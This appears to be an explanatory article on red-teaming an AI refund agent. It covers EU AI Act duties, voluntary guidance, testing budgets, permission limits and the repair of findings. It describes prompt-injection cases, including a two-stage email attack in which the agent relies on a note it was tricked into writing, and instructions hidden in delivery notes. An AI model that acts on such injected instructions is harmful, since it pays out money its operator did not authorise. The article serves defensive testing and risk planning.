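Some human testing may be unnecessary. Microsoft's safety training for its Phi-3.5 models used only English, but when the company tested the models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, refusals carried over surprisingly well. A retailer with Spanish customers might start with a short automated test in Spanish and hire a Spanish-speaking tester if it finds problems. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that they don't know how far this holds for less common languages.

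Dheekonda likewise told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better than the agent at long chains of reasoning, deception that depends heavily on context, and attacks with few past examples to copy. An attack on a product that nobody has tested before may involve all three.

### What the law requires and what guidance advises

The EU's AI Act places its clearest red-teaming duties on developers of the most advanced models rather than on businesses that pay to use them. Recital 114 says these developers should evaluate their models, especially before first release, carry out and document adversarial testing, and continue to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The recital explains the law's purpose, while Article 55 contains the binding duties.

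The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers one way to show that they meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission says that the safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies. Those that sign it make commitments on all three of the points that critics raise:

- **Scope:** evaluations include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so a fixed list of prompts isn't enough. The code gives red teaming as one suitable method among several.
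- **Context:** tests match the way companies are likely to use the model, including the tools they connect to it. This could cover agents that read email, but not one retailer's £200 limit.
- **Repetition:** developers complete a full assessment before release, and another when a material change, such as new tools or new uses, undermines their reasons for accepting the risks. In between, they run lighter tests at trigger points they have chosen in advance. For their most capable models, they also update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, with some exceptions.

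The code suggests giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Outside evaluators often get much less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that short deadlines and limited access can make evaluations less rigorous and reduce confidence in the results.

For companies that build or use AI products, the act's main testing duties apply to high-risk systems, including some used in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but software that screens job applicants could be. Article 9 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to test it before launch against measures and thresholds that suit its purpose. The provider must also manage risks, including foreseeable misuse, throughout the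 system's life. A company that builds its own high-risk product on a rented model may count as its provider.

Article 26 covers deployers, the businesses that use a high-risk system. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Neither article mentions red teaming by name.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. Amendments in July 2026 moved the main start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's law firm summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is now 2 August 2028. The delay does not apply to the duties of developers of the most advanced models. The same amendments expand the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

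The American and British documents are voluntary guidance. NIST's generative AI profile suggests actions on governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment and disclosure of incidents. CAISI's more recent work on agents emphasises that evaluators have to keep updating their tests. OWASP's red-teaming guide takes a broad approach that combines conventional adversarial testing with methods specific to AI. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software.

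Most of this guidance supports the critics' view that testing should cover more than jailbreaks and be repeated, but a British retailer with a refund agent is largely free to choose its own tests. The retailer will probably still be held responsible for what the agent tells customers, as Air Canada was in British Columbia.

### Two ways to spend 20 days

Suppose the retailer doubles its testing budget for the agent's first year from 10 days to 20. It could use most of those days for a deep test before launch or keep many of them for later. The figures in this example are illustrative.

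| Work | Days, deep launch test | Days, retesting |
|---|---|---|
| Write the threat model with refund staff | 2 | 2 |
| Run automated attacks and read the results | 2 | 2 |
| Attack the inbox and refund function by hand | 8 | 3 |
| Test the login, mail server and other ordinary software | 3 | 1 |
| Try ordinary customer requests, with refund staff as judges | 2 | 1 |
| Check repairs | 2 | 2 |
| Set up a nightly automated list | 0 | 2 |
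| Test again after launch | 1 | 7 |
| **Total** | **20** | **20** |

With eight days for the inbox and refund function, a tester has time to discover a two-stage attack. The first email persuades the agent to add a note to an order saying that the goods were returned. A week later, a second email asks for the refund, and the agent relies on its own note. A tester with only three days might never try an attack that takes a week. The retesting plan also allows just one day for ordinary software, so testers could easily miss a forgotten staff account like the one that exposed McHire.

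The deep plan is weaker after launch. Suppose the retailer connects a parcel-tracking tool in month six. The deep plan's one remaining day is enough to rerun old attacks and read the results, but not to develop new attacks that hide instructions in delivery notes. The retesting plan has seven days left after launch, three for one-day sessions during the year and four for work after major changes. It would have a good chance of catching that vulnerability before the tool goes live.

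Neither plan pays for testers who speak the customers' other languages, and neither could rule out rare failures.

A rough calculation can help the retailer choose. Suppose any undetected weakness costs £1,000 a month. A weakness present at launch can do damage for 12 months, while one that arrives at a random point in the year has six months on average. Suppose also that the deep plan has a 50% chance of finding a launch weakness that the retesting plan would miss. Its expected saving is:

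0.5 × 12 × £1,000 = £6,000

Now suppose the retailer plans three major changes, each with a 40% chance of creating a weakness that only the retesting plan would catch before release. The expected saving from retesting is:

3 × 0.4 × 6 × £1,000 = £7,200

Retesting is slightly better if the retailer makes three changes, but with two it saves only £4,800 and the deep test is better. The retailer can only guess at the probabilities, but it knows roughly how many changes it has planned. If the agent will handle something riskier than refunds on its first day, such as medical records, a year's average is the wrong basis for the decision, because one early failure could do irreversible harm. The deep test should then come first, even if the launch has to wait until the company can afford retests too.

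### When a limit is better than another test

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that if a model reads untrusted text, it could produce any output, including any private information it has been given. Under that assumption, the retailer should first ask how much damage a successful attack could do, and then whether it can reduce that damage without relying on the model.

Suppose the retailer lowers the automatic refund limit from £200 to £50, caps the agent's refunds at £1,000 a day, and has staff handle everything else. As long as the payment software enforces both limits, the agent cannot lose more than £1,000 a day, however many hostile emails arrive. An attacker could still use up the day's allowance and leave honest customers waiting for staff, but that is a smaller problem than an unlimited loss.

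Testing the refund limits takes only a few attempts to get a £51 refund or a refund that would take the day's total over £1,000. Testers would need to send about 3,000 hostile emails without a success to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 succeeds.

The limits take up staff time. If the retailer pays 40 refunds a day and one in five is above £50, staff have to approve eight a day. At five minutes each, that comes to about 167 hours over 250 working days, or 21 days of work. The whole testing budget is roughly the same number of days, although a refund clerk's day usually costs much less than a specialist tester's. Removing access that the agent never needed, such as the order history of customers who haven't contacted it, costs far less.

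Limiting permissions works best when the harm comes from an action that software can block and that few honest customers need. It can't stop the agent from telling a customer she has 60 days to return a lamp when the policy allows 30, so testers still have to look for that kind of mistake.

### When a narrow or single test is enough

A company choosing between two models for a children's story-writing app could reasonably start with only a jailbreak suite, because the app has no tools or private data and the main danger is unsuitable text. If the company later adds a chat history or a payment page, it should test the finished app separately.

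A single test can be enough for a short-lived system, or when the result will settle a decision. If a one-day trial shows that the refund agent pays anyone who claims to be the chief executive, the retailer doesn't need 19 more days of testing to know it should postpone the launch.

The EU code also lets developers rely on earlier assessments that are still appropriate. They can skip outside evaluation of a model that meets the code's conditions for being at least as safe as one they have already assessed. Similarly, the retailer could reuse its earlier test results when it changes only the colour of its chat window.

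### From finding to repair

None of this spending makes the agent safer until somebody acts on the results. Suppose a tester reports that the agent will pay two refunds of £150 on one £200 order. If nobody fixes the problem, the next dishonest customer is as likely to succeed as before.

The finding first needs an owner with the authority to change something. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to deal with them. In the retailer's case, the owner might be the engineer in charge of payments, who changes the software so that refunds on an order cannot exceed its price. The tester then repeats the original attack and tries three refunds of £70. The tester also checks for side effects, as Majumdar and colleagues advise, by making sure an honest customer can still get two partial refunds when two plates in a set arrive broken.

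The number of findings the retailer's engineers can repair should influence how much testing it buys. If they have time for only five repairs before launch, another 50 findings mainly help the retailer choose a better five. It might get more from cutting two days of attacks and spending the money on engineering time. Automated tools widen the gap between findings and repairs, and Help Net Security warns that a dashboard with 232 critical findings is easy to mistake for security. Someone has to decide which findings to repair, which to accept as known risks and which are mistakes by the automated judge.

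Accepting a risk can be sensible if its owner records the reason. The EU code asks developers to explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. A retailer could do this in one line: "We accept that the agent sometimes believes false claims about broken mugs, as long as it can't refund more than £50." If a manager later proposes raising the limit to £500, an engineer who checks that line will know the decision needs to be reviewed.
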